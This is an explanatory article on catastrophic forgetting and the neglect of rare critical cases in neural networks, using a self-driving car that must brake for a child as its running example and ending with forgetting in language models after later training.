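# Catastrophic forgetting and the neglect of rare but critical cases in neural networks

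## How networks are trained and two ways they fail on rare cases

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a command to steer or brake. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Engineers start with random weights and run an algorithm that adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples called the training data.

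Training can leave a network with the wrong response to an uncommon situation in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, the network learns the right response and then loses it while training on other material. In neglect of a rare case, the network never learns the right response, even though the training data contained examples of it. The finished network fails the same way either way, so telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how the training went.

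### Training in small steps

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. This measure is the loss, a number for each example that grows as the network's output departs from the desired one. If the human driver in a recorded scene braked and the network's output is to carry on, the loss on that scene is high. Training aims at a low average loss over all N examples:

L(w) = (1/N) × [ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓ_N(w)]

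Here w stands for all the weights together and ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on example i. The gradient of L, written ∇L, lists for each weight how fast the average loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new w = old w − γ ∇L(old w)

The factor γ, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 3.0 with a gradient entry of 2.0 becomes 2.8. The algorithm then computes the gradient at the new weights and takes another step, repeating this many thousands of times.

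Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the data for every step, which is very slow with millions of examples. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient from a small selection of examples, called a minibatch or batch. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) explains that stochastic gradient descent in the strict sense uses one example per batch, while ordinary gradient descent uses all N. In practice, people use the name for any batch smaller than the whole dataset. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes batches of 16 to 256 examples as typical. Minibatch estimates are noisier, but in that book's worked example on data about stars, training with them levelled off after about 30 passes through the data (epochs), while full gradient descent needed 2,000 to reach a similar loss.

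Each step depends only on the loss for the current batch. This matters for rare cases because the network stores what it learned from earlier batches only in its weights, and the new step changes those weights.

### Random and sequential order

So the order in which examples arrive matters. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) use "schedule" to mean the probability, at each moment of training, that the next example comes from each of the available datasets. Under random sampling, these probabilities stay constant and every example is drawn independently from the same mixture. Under sequential training, the probability of drawing from the first dataset is 1 for a while, then falls to 0 and stays there.

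Engineers usually approximate random sampling by shuffling the whole data set and cutting it into batches, and *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* recommends a fresh shuffle for every epoch. A shuffled pass uses every example exactly once, whereas N independent draws from N examples have about a 37% chance of missing any particular one. The difference hardly matters for a kind of case with hundreds of examples.

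The gradient of a batch drawn at random from the mixed training data points, on average, in the same direction as the gradient of the whole mixture. In the second phase of sequential training, the gradient reflects only the second material. *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) describes the simplest case, in which a network receives all the data for class A and then all the data for class B, and notes that this violates an assumption behind stochastic gradient descent.

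The order of training examples alone can determine whether a network forgets. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that a network that forgets the first of two tasks when trained on them in sequence can learn both when the examples are interleaved, so the forgetting does not come from a lack of capacity. For linear models, *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves that a random order helps. If one set of weights could solve all the tasks and they come in random order, an upper bound on the expected forgetting falls towards zero as the number of tasks grows, even if no task is repeated. Earlier work had constructed a fixed order for which forgetting does not fall towards zero. The theorem does not cover deep networks, but it separates the effect of order from the effect of repetition, which earlier results on random orders had not separated.

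### A child in one scene out of 10,000

Suppose a network learns to drive from 10 million recorded scenes. In 1,000 of them, or one in 10,000, a child steps into the road, and the right response is to brake.

With random sampling and batches of 256 scenes, the average number of child scenes per batch is

256 × 1/10,000 = 0.0256

and 1/0.0256 is about 39, so such a scene turns up about once in 39 batches. The spacing is irregular. The chance that a batch contains no child is 0.9999²⁵⁶, or about 97.5%, and the chance of a run of 100 batches without one is about 8%. In a training run of any length the network will go through many such runs.

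The illustrative figure of one in 10,000 is roughly in line with real driving logs. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search through 6,391,012 miles of logs at Waymo, the robotaxi company. Automatic rules and a multimodal language model picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, as unusual and challenging. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total, covering all unusual situations combined, from construction zones to furniture in the road. A child stepping out would account for some fraction of that 0.03%.

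Public data sets are unbalanced too, even when their makers look for rare things. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, describe a widely used collection from Boston and Singapore. They chose its 1,000 scenes by hand, with a preference for rare objects and dangerous situations, yet the least common class of object has one annotation for every 10,000 of the most common. The *data card nuScenes* lists 2,066 boxes around children and 208,240 around adults, about one to a hundred. These counts probably make the data look more varied than it is, since the annotators marked each object twice a second and one child can account for dozens of boxes. Presumably only a minority of those children were stepping into the road.

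Now suppose the engineers put the child scenes first. They train the network on those 1,000 scenes repeatedly until it brakes reliably, then move on to the other 9,999,000, which make up about 39,000 batches of ordinary driving in which no child steps out. Each step lowers the loss on scenes where the right action is usually to keep going, and the loss doesn't measure whether the network would still brake for a child. Both kinds of scene use the same weights, and this overlap is the core of Robert French's explanation of forgetting. Training on ordinary driving can therefore erase the braking response, so that the car drives on towards the child. This abrupt loss of something a network had learned, caused by training on other material, is called catastrophic forgetting.

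Suppose instead that the engineers shuffle all the scenes. The child scenes now appear throughout training, with no long final phase without them. Yet each is usually the only one in its batch of 256, and dozens of batches without a child follow it. Child scenes make up one ten-thousandth of the terms in the average loss over the whole data set. The network may reach a low average loss and drive well almost everywhere without ever learning the braking response. This is neglect of a rare case, the failure to learn a rare kind of case even though it is present in the training data.

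Neither result is certain. Training on ordinary scenes can help a network respond to rare ones. For example, ordinary driving includes adults who step off the kerb, and a network that learns to brake for them may also brake for children. A network's capacity, roughly how much it can represent, also affects what it learns from a few examples.

### Did the network ever respond correctly?

Measurements on a finished system cannot show which failure occurred. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports tests of eight pedestrian detectors on four data sets. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and the average miss rate was 20.14% higher. The same results could occur if children were rare in the training data or if the detectors learned to recognize children and later forgot. Size may also be a cause, because children take up less of the image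 and the pedestrians that the detectors missed tended to be small.

In principle, engineers can tell forgetting from neglect by saving copies of the network at intervals during training and testing each copy on a set of child scenes kept out of the training data. If an earlier copy braked and the final one does not, the network forgot. If no copy ever braked, even though the training data contained such scenes, the network neglected them.

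Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, made a formal version of this test for image classification. A learning event occurs when the network's answer for a training image changes from wrong to right between two consecutive steps, and a forgetting event when it changes from right to wrong. An image with no learning event is one the network never learned. (When Toneva and colleagues rank images by how often the network forgot them, they count the never-learned ones as forgotten infinitely often. That is convenient for finding difficult images, but it merges the two failures that matter here.)

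In this study, networks trained on shuffled data still forgot many examples. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training images were never forgotten once learned, across five separate runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, only 31.3% were never forgotten. Most of this forgetting is probably much milder than the loss of a whole task, because shuffled training shows the image again and the network can relearn it. But you can't identify the type of failure from the training schedule alone, because a network can forget the child between one exposure and the next even under random sampling.

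In this test, Toneva and colleagues checked an image only when it came up in a batch, because checking every image after every step would have taken too much computation. Their counts of forgetting are therefore lower bounds. In the driving example, a particular child scene comes up once per epoch, or about once every 39,000 batches. A network could learn to brake for that scene and lose the response again between two checks. The record would then show no correct response, and the forgetting would look like neglect.

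A network can also respond correctly for the wrong reason. If it was trained only on scenes with children, it may have learned to brake at everything, and it will still pass a test that contains only such scenes. So the engineers should count the braking as learned only if the same copy of the network both brakes for children and keeps driving on an empty street, preferably at several checks in a row.

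A forgetting score cannot replace this history. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026), a theoretical study of tasks learned one after another, defines forgetting as the error on an earlier task after all later training minus the error just after the network trained on that task, averaged over the earlier tasks. Error here means the squared distance between the current weights and the best weights for the task. This is a sensible way to define the loss of what was learned, but the difference is zero if the error was large to begin with and stays equally large, so a network that never learned to brake for the child can have a perfect forgetting score.

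In an experiment in *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia* (2024), Wang, Geng and colleagues found that a network can fail to learn even when there is little to make it forget. They gave a network a single pass through CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Every class was equally likely at every moment, so there were no rare classes and no later tasks to overwrite earlier ones. Accuracy stayed below 10% for a network that started from random weights. Wang and colleagues call this "ignorance" and attribute it to the single pass. Consistent with this explanation, on the smaller CIFAR-10 set, extra training steps on the same data did about as well as more elaborate remedies that took the same time. Neglect of rare cases is a similar problem, but it affects only part of what the network has to learn. The network gets enough training on ordinary scenes and too little on the child.

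### Rare, critical, catastrophic, absent

A case is rare if it seldom occurs and critical if a mistake on it causes harm, and it can be one without the other. A hot-air balloon above the motorway is rare, but ignoring it does no harm. A red light is critical but very common, so a network has many chances to learn it. The child in the road is both rare and critical. An ordinary loss function does not account for the difference in harm between the child and the balloon unless someone builds it in, and measuring harm is a separate problem.

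"Catastrophic" in "catastrophic forgetting" refers to the loss of learning. Van de Ven and colleagues trace the word to the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who chose it in 1989 because their networks forgot so much more than people do. A network that abruptly loses the ability to name garden flowers has forgotten catastrophically, even though nobody is hurt. Some theorists reserve the word for forgetting that does not shrink to zero no matter how many tasks follow. A catastrophe in the everyday sense is a very harmful event, which can happen without any forgetting.

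A harmful event is also poor evidence of either failure. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. The regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. Waymo said the system detected the child and slowed, The Washington Times (2026) reported. If that is right, the collision is not evidence that the car's network had forgotten or neglected anything.

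Some cases are missing from the training data. In the driving data set *DrivIng* (2026), the dusk recordings contain no annotated animals, and the night recordings contain nobody in the class "OtherPedestrian". A network trained on this set alone may still brake for a deer at dusk by generalizing from animals in daylight. If it does not, the record will show no correct response at any point, as with neglect, so engineers also have to count the examples to tell the two apart. If the data contain 1,000 scenes with children, they can change how often and when the network trains on them, but if there are none, they have to record or simulate some.

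## Catastrophic forgetting and French's explanation of it

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add. It had 28 input units for the two digits and the arithmetic sign, 24 output units for the answer, and 50 hidden units, which lie between input and output. McCloskey and Cohen first trained it on 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it made no mistakes. They then trained it on 17 "twos" facts (2 + 1 to 2 + 9 and 1 + 2 to 9 + 2) without going back to the ones. Within five trials on the twos, the share of ones facts it got right fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and after 15 trials the network got none of them right. (The two sets share 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, so these figures presumably leave those sums out.)

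The result is easy to reproduce. In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) built the same network, removed the shared sums and averaged the results over five runs. ("Connectionist" was then the usual word for such networks.) Before training on the twos, the network answered all 16 remaining ones problems correctly. After one pass through the twos, it answered an average of 8.6 correctly, and after five passes, 2.8.

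Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem with a different task. His networks were trained on items one after another and then had to tell those items from new ones, as people do in a standard memory test. He tried networks of several sizes and types, and all of them rapidly forgot items they had learned well. Their ability to tell old items from new ones also fell, or went up and down, as they learned more, which is odd for a model of memory.

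People forget too, but much more gradually. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. Even when their recall of the new list had levelled off, they could still produce more than half of the old one. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it lost practically all the old pairs before it got a single new one right. More than thirty years later, van de Ven and colleagues still write that people can learn continually and that deep networks almost completely lack this ability.

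### The argument from overlap

McCloskey and Cohen already suspected that shared weights caused catastrophic forgetting. The cognitive scientist Robert French turned this suspicion into a claim he could test. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991), he argued roughly as follows.

A network has no separate slot for 3 + 1. Its answer depends on many of the same weights as its answer to 3 + 2. Training on a new item moves those weights, but not all of them equally. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient in a network with hidden layers, makes large changes to the weights around a highly active unit and very small ones around a unit whose activity is near zero. Now take an old item that activates the same hidden units as the new one. Its answer depends on the very weights that training is moving, so its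 answer moves as well. An old item that activates other units is mostly safe. French concluded that catastrophic forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between internal representations, and that reducing the overlap would reduce the forgetting. (A representation, in this sense, is the pattern of activity that an input produces across the hidden units.)

A look-up table is the limiting case. It stores each entry separately, so a new entry never damages an old one, but it can't generalize to inputs that aren't in the table. A network whose representations spread over all its units can generalize to new inputs, but that spread also makes it forget. French wanted representations in between, which he called semi-distributed.

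French measured the overlap between two inputs by taking the smaller of their two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. If one input produces the pattern (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. He suggested that interference between two items is directly proportional to their overlap.

### How much one lesson disturbs another

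For a single linear unit, a short derivation gives the exact size of the disturbance. The unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is w·x, the dot product of weights and inputs. Let e be the error on a new input, meaning the target minus the output, and let the loss be half the squared error. One step of gradient descent then changes the weights by γ × e × x_new, where γ is the learning rate. The output on an old input changes by the dot product of that weight change with the old input:

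change in old output = γ × e × (x_new · x_old)

Suppose the unit has weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and has learned to output 1 for the old pattern (1, 1, 0). Its output for the new pattern (0, 1, 1) is 0.5 and the target is 0, so the error is −0.5. The patterns share one active input, so their dot product is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single step changes the weights to (0.5, 0.25, −0.25). The output for the new pattern is now 0, but the output for the old one has dropped from 1 to 0.75, even though the unit wasn't trained to change it. If the new pattern had been (0, 0, 1), the dot product would have been 0 and the old output would have stayed at 1.

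The error matters as much as the overlap. If the target for the new pattern had been 0.5, the unit's output would already have been correct and no weights would have changed. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a report on a workshop, French likewise writes that forgetting is worst when high overlap combines with a large output error. In driving, a street with a child in it looks nearly identical to the same street a second earlier without the child, but the two call for opposite responses. If the network has come to brake on the empty street as well, correcting that mistake will also weaken its braking for the child.

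Overlap improves the old answer when the old and new items call for a change in the same direction. This is why practice on adults stepping off the kerb can improve a network's response to children doing the same. The same term in the formula produces both generalization and interference, depending on its sign.

The amount of earlier practice does not appear in it. French reported that a network trained 1,000 times on an association forgets it as quickly as one trained 100 times, so training longer on the child scenes before moving on may help very little. The learning rate does appear, but lowering it only means more steps. Every step on the new pattern (0, 1, 1) moves the weights along the same line, and training stops at the same point, with the old answer at 0.75.

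French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, confirmed that learning more slowly does not prevent forgetting in a network with a hidden layer. The network first learned to reproduce twelve simple patterns. French then taught it two new pairs, designed to conflict with the first twelve patterns, at learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.0001. At every rate, the network never got more than one of the twelve old patterns right afterwards, and over 50 runs it got no more than 1% of them right.

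For a network with hidden layers, the same reasoning gives an approximation that holds for small steps. Write f(x) for one output of the network and ∇f(x) for the list of how fast that output would rise with each weight. Then

change in f(x_old) ≈ γ × e × (∇f(x_new) · ∇f(x_old))

In the linear unit, ∇f(x) is x. In a deeper network with a linear output unit, the part of ∇f for the last layer of weights is the pattern of hidden activity. The last layer's contribution to interference is therefore the dot product of two hidden patterns, which is close to what French measured. For each hidden unit, he used the smaller of the two activations instead of their product, but with activations between 0 and 1, both measures are zero only if no hidden unit is active for both inputs. The earlier layers also contribute to interference, so a measure based on hidden activity alone leaves some of it out.

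A larger step can do much more damage than the approximation suggests. French described "weight cliffs", where a small change in the weights destroys what the network had learned. He cited experiments by Kolen and Pollack, who trained a network with nine weights to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They tried 40,000 combinations of values for two of the starting weights and found that tiny differences could determine whether the network learned quickly or failed to learn within 200 passes. This shows how rugged the landscape is even for an extremely simple problem. But it is only indirect evidence about forgetting, because Kolen and Pollack measured how long learning took, not how much old learning a step destroyed.

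### Sharpening the representations

If overlap causes forgetting, reducing overlap should reduce forgetting. French tested this with activation sharpening. At each training step, the algorithm picks the few most active hidden units, raises their activations a fifth of the way towards 1, and lowers all the others by a fifth. A chosen unit at 0.6 goes up to 0.68, and an unchosen unit at 0.5 goes down to 0.4. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights between the input and hidden layers so that the same input will produce the sharper pattern next time. After that, the network trains on the output as usual. After many rounds, each input activates a few hidden units strongly and many others only weakly.

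French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations, then taught it one more and went back to one of the eleven. At first the network nearly always failed on it. He therefore counted the training cycles that it needed to relearn the association, averaged over 20 runs:

| Units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
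| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the larger averages may be too low. Measured overlap and relearning time rose and fell roughly together, as they should if his explanation is right. He also proposed sharpening the smallest number of units that yields enough distinct patterns for all the inputs. One active unit out of eight gives 8 patterns, which is too few for eleven associations, while two give 28. Two was also the best setting in the experiment. Sharpening sped up relearning, but on the first test after the new lesson the old answer was still usually wrong.

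French expected sharpening to reduce the network's ability to generalize, because fewer units contribute to each answer. The evidence from the French workshop report is mixed. Stephan Lewandowsky, another speaker there, had run simulations in which sharpening reduced interference without hurting generalization. Removing overlap by narrowing the range of inputs to which each hidden unit responds did hurt generalization. French reported that sharpening stopped working on large data sets, because there are too few patterns with so few active units.

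Any loss of generalization would probably affect rare cases most. A network trained on 1,000 examples of children and hundreds of thousands of adults has to learn much about children from the adult examples, which it can do only through shared units.

### Lost, or only out of reach

A network that gives a wrong answer may still retain some of what it learned. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who founded the experimental study of memory in the 19th century, measured how much faster he could relearn a list that he could no longer recite. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this method, called the savings measure, to the addition network. After training it on the ones and then the twos, they trained it on a mixture of ones and threes. The threes were new, and a control run showed that they were no harder than the ones. Three passes raised the score on the ones from 12.5% to 86.3%, and two more raised it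 to 97.5%. Over the first 25 passes, the network relearned the ones significantly faster than it learned the threes, which showed that the weights had retained something of the ones.

They therefore objected to the original experiment. Teachers do not drop the ones on the day they introduce the twos, and a few reminders would be enough to exploit the savings. In another simulation, they phased in new problems while phasing out the old, over five overlapping stages. After 35 passes and 2,730 trials with no ones problems, the network still got 91% of them right. So catastrophic forgetting depends heavily on training in strict blocks, and rehearsal, which mixes old examples into new training, prevents much of it.

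French accepted that savings are real, but thought rapid relearning was not enough for a creature in a harsh environment, because it may not get a chance to relearn. The same holds for a self-driving car that has forgotten to brake for a child and needs a few more examples to relearn it. Savings are not guaranteed either. In the experiment with the twelve patterns, the network took as long to relearn them as it had taken to learn them.

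There is some evidence that animals can forget in this way. André Ferrara, at the University of Liège, studied rats that pressed a lever for food available after a fixed delay. The rats pressed fastest around the time they expected the food, so the peak showed which delay they had learned. Rats that learned a delay of 40 seconds, then 8, then 40 again showed no savings from their earlier learning, and took as long to switch back to 40 as they had taken to switch to 8. Other rats learned both delays together, with food sometimes at 8 seconds and sometimes at 40. After a long spell with only the 40-second delay, they could switch rapidly to 8 and back again.

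French interpreted the first result as catastrophic forgetting and noted that a simple network would behave in almost the same way. This interpretation is reasonable, but others are possible. A rat might shift its expectation at a fixed pace regardless of what it remembers. Rats trained on both delays had also learned that delays vary, which could itself speed up switching.

### Is overlap really to blame?

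Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, attributed catastrophic forgetting to the training rule rather than the architecture. Ordinary backpropagation adjusts the weights of every active unit, including those that respond to the familiar part of an input. Under Kortge's rule, the network first generates a reconstruction of the new pattern. The rule then concentrates the weight changes on the difference between the pattern and its reconstruction, which he called the novelty vector.

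The linear example shows why this can work. A linear network that has learned to reproduce only (1, 1, 0), starting from zero weights, turns (0, 1, 1) into (0.5, 0.5, 0). Subtracting this output from the input gives the novelty vector, (−0.5, 0.5, 1), whose dot product with the old pattern is 0. If the unit from the earlier example changes its weights along this vector with a learning rate of 2/3, they go from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to about (0.67, 0.33, −0.33). The unit then outputs 0 for the new pattern and still outputs 1 for the old one.

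The two inputs overlap as much as before, yet the unit forgets nothing. This looks like a serious objection to French if "overlap" means that two inputs have something in common, but less so if it means that training on them moves the weights in similar directions. French took the second view and counted Kortge's rule among the methods that work by reducing overlap. French and Kortge therefore agree about the mechanism, and Kortge adds that a network can keep its distributed representations and still avoid some of the damage. It is unclear how far this carries over to large nonlinear networks, because the novelty vector removes the interference exactly only in the linear case.

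Another objection is that interference nearly disappears if the network has first trained on a large body of similar items, as Phil Hetherington reported at the workshop French described. This earlier training leads the network to encode new items with less overlap between them. The result fits French's explanation well, but it undermines any claim that networks always forget catastrophically, because McCloskey and Cohen's network started from random weights.

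French replied that prior training helps only if the new items follow regularities the network has already learned. Penguins, for example, break most of the rules about birds, and bats follow many of them without being birds. For a harder test, he picked 20 pairs of mushrooms from a database, each with one edible and one poisonous mushroom that differed in at most three of 22 attributes. After a standard network had learned one mushroom from each pair, learning the other caused significant interference. Like these mushrooms, rare critical cases often look like ordinary ones but require a different response, so prior training on ordinary cases may protect them less than it protects other cases.

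### Two learning systems

Using two sets of weights might solve the problem if one set cannot take in new material without damaging the old. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the mammalian brain works this way. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly stores new experiences as sparse patterns that overlap little. It then repeatedly reinstates them for the neocortex, which slowly learns the structure that many experiences share.

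They illustrated the danger of learning new material too quickly with a network trained on facts about plants and animals. When they drilled it on the fact that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly, it began to treat other animals, and to some extent plants, as if they also swam and could not fly. When they mixed the penguin in with the rest of the material, the network learned about it more slowly but with very little interference.

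French objected that slow transfer to the neocortex does not by itself protect old memories, and his evidence was the experiment with the twelve patterns. This objection does not fully address the proposal by McClelland and his colleagues, because they also called for interleaving old examples with new ones. But French also asked where the old examples would come from. He could still picture his grandfather's kitchen table after twenty years without seeing it, though he had seen thousands of other tables in that time.

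French's own model had two networks. One was the long-term store, and the other learned each new item together with approximations of old ones, called pseudopatterns, that the store generated from random inputs. The weights of the learning network then replaced those of the store. French had the model learn the voting records and party of 20 members of the US Congress, one member at a time. At the end, a standard network still got about 40% of them right, while French's model got 65% right with five pseudopatterns for each new item and 85% with 50. The hidden representations also became more compact, although French had not built in any sharpening, and he saw this as further support for the link between overlap and forgetting.

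McClelland (2013) later softened the contrast between fast and slow learning. *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* allows for rapid learning in the neocortex when new information fits what is already stored there. The interference formula suggests the same. If a new fact fits, the network's answer is already nearly right, so the error is small and even fast learning changes the network little.

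Learning too many patterns can also cause a problem, which Noel and Amanda Sharkey described in 1995 as catastrophic remembering. Some networks are trained to reproduce their inputs, and a good copy is taken as a sign that the network has received the input before. After enough patterns, such a network may learn to copy any input. It then reproduces new inputs perfectly, so they can't be distinguished from familiar ones. An engineer who relied on poor copies to detect unfamiliar scenes would get no warning.

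### Protecting the weights that matter

Another way to keep old learning is to hold the important weights in place. French tried an early version with Nick Chater in 2002, but only for small networks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, made the idea practical for larger ones. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

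L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, Fᵢ is its importance for that task, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiff for important weights and slack for the others. The hope is that a large network has many good solutions to the new task, one of them close to the old weights.

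The importance Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the exact definition:

Fᵢ = average over old inputs x of { average over answers y of [∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ]² }

The network assigns a probability p(y|x) to each answer y, and the inner average weights the answers by these probabilities. Fᵢ is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the network's answers on typical old data.

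Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on a series of tasks made from handwritten digits, each with its own fixed scrambling of the pixels. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much more, but kept the network from learning the next task properly. When the penalty depended on each weight's importance, the network learned new tasks and kept the old ones. In a harder test, a single network was trained on ten Atari games in turn. The maximum total score was 10, for human-level play or better on every game. With ordinary training, the score never rose above 1. With elastic weight consolidation, the network could play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks.

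In Van de Ven's comparison on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, the penalty raised final accuracy from 69.5% to 84.9% when he computed the importance exactly. With the cruder calculation that popular software uses, accuracy was 83.4%. The method is still in use. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), for example, describes it with the same kind of average over the data.

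That average is a problem for rare cases. None of these studies tests how well the method protects a rare kind of case within the old data, so the following argument is derived from the formula rather than from experiments.

Suppose a network has learned to drive from a mixture in which one scene in 10,000 contains a child in the road, and engineers now train it further on scenes from a new city. Take a weight that affects the output only when a child is present, and let the squared gradient in the definition average g² over the child scenes. It is 0 in all the others, so

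F_child = (1/10,000) × g² + (9,999/10,000) × 0 = g²/10,000

A weight with the same squared gradient on every scene has an importance of g², so its spring is 10,000 times as stiff as the child weight's. If the new training pushes on both weights with the same constant force b, each moves a distance of b/(λF), where the spring balances the push. The child weight therefore moves 10,000 times as far. Raising λ by a factor of 10,000 would hold the child weight in place, but it would also stiffen the springs on the common weights by the same factor and leave the network too rigid to learn about the new city.

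The true ratio may well be smaller. A network is usually less confident in rare cases, and the squared gradient is larger when confidence is lower. For a choice between braking and driving on, the squared gradient is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability the network gives its top answer. If q is 0.999 for ordinary scenes and 0.9 for scenes with children, each scene with children counts about 90 times as much, and the ratio falls from 10,000 to about 110.

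Ordinary driving scenes also help protect the weights they share with the child scenes. French's remedy could therefore work against elastic weight consolidation. The more a network separates its representation of the child from everything else, the more the braking response depends on weights that the penalty hardly protects.

Engineers often estimate the importance from a small sample, which makes the problem worse. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 examples were enough for a stable estimate on CIFAR-10, and van de Ven tested a version with 500. The chance that 200 random driving scenes include at least one child is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. For 500 scenes it is about 5%. In samples without a child, the estimated importance of the child weight is exactly zero, so it has no spring. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also protected an Atari game only after the network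 had seen at least 20 million frames of it, so a game that seldom came up could go without protection.

A check by Kirkpatrick and colleagues points to a related weakness. They added noise to the weights of a network that had learned a single game, choosing only changes that should have had no effect according to the importance estimates. The score fell as much as it did with noise rated only fairly safe. They concluded that the method is overconfident that certain weights do not matter. They measured the overall score and not rare situations within the game, so the result does not confirm the derivation, but it shows that a low importance estimate is weak evidence that a weight is safe to change.

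Engineers who know which cases are critical can avoid this dilution. They can compute importance over the 1,000 child scenes alone and use it in a separate penalty, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues do for each game. The child weight then has an importance of g² instead of g²/10,000, and the engineers can set λ for that penalty without making all the other weights harder to change.

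## What large language models lose in later training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. At each position in the text, it gives every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word, a probability of coming next. Developers first train the network on a huge and varied body of text, a stage called pretraining. The loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the token that came next.

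Later training adapts the model through continued pretraining or fine-tuning. Continued pretraining keeps the same loss but uses a narrower corpus, such as computer code or text in another language. Fine-tuning usually needs far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. The best-known use is instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable.

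These stages are a form of sequential training, like teaching the addition network the ones and then the twos. A model that trains only on maths gets no practice in medieval history or drug interactions. Large models lose much less than the addition network, which forgot nearly everything it had learned earlier, but their losses are uneven and easy to miss.

### Answers that go from right to wrong

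An overall test score can hide forgetting, because newly correct answers make up for lost ones. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models' answers to each question before and after a stage of training. They tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on multiple-choice questions from 12 public tests. Their raw measure of forgetting, F, is the share of all questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly afterwards.

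Lucky guesses inflate F. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either has the answer or picks one of the k options at random. For every lucky guess there are then k − 1 unlucky ones on average, so at an accuracy of a, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. Multiplying this by the later error rate gives an estimate of how many lucky guesses turned into errors:

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

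Corrected forgetting is F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, and no wrong answer becomes right. Then forgetting (F) is 10%, the part attributed to luck (F_chance) is (0.2/3) × 0.3 = 2%, and corrected forgetting is 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which does not follow from its formula.) The correction is probably too small, so the corrected figures may still include some luck. The model often still has to guess on questions it guessed before, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time, not the 30% used above. With that error rate, luck would account for 5% in the example.

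Here is a selection of the corrected results, as percentages of all questions:

| Later training | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 7.6 | 6.2 |
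| Continued pretraining on maths | Qwen2.5 Math, 7 billion | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| A small set of reasoning examples | s1.1, 32 billion | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| A large set of maths problems | OpenMath2, 8 billion | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Most of these losses are moderate. The exception is OpenMath2, which lost more than half of the 54.5% that it could have lost.

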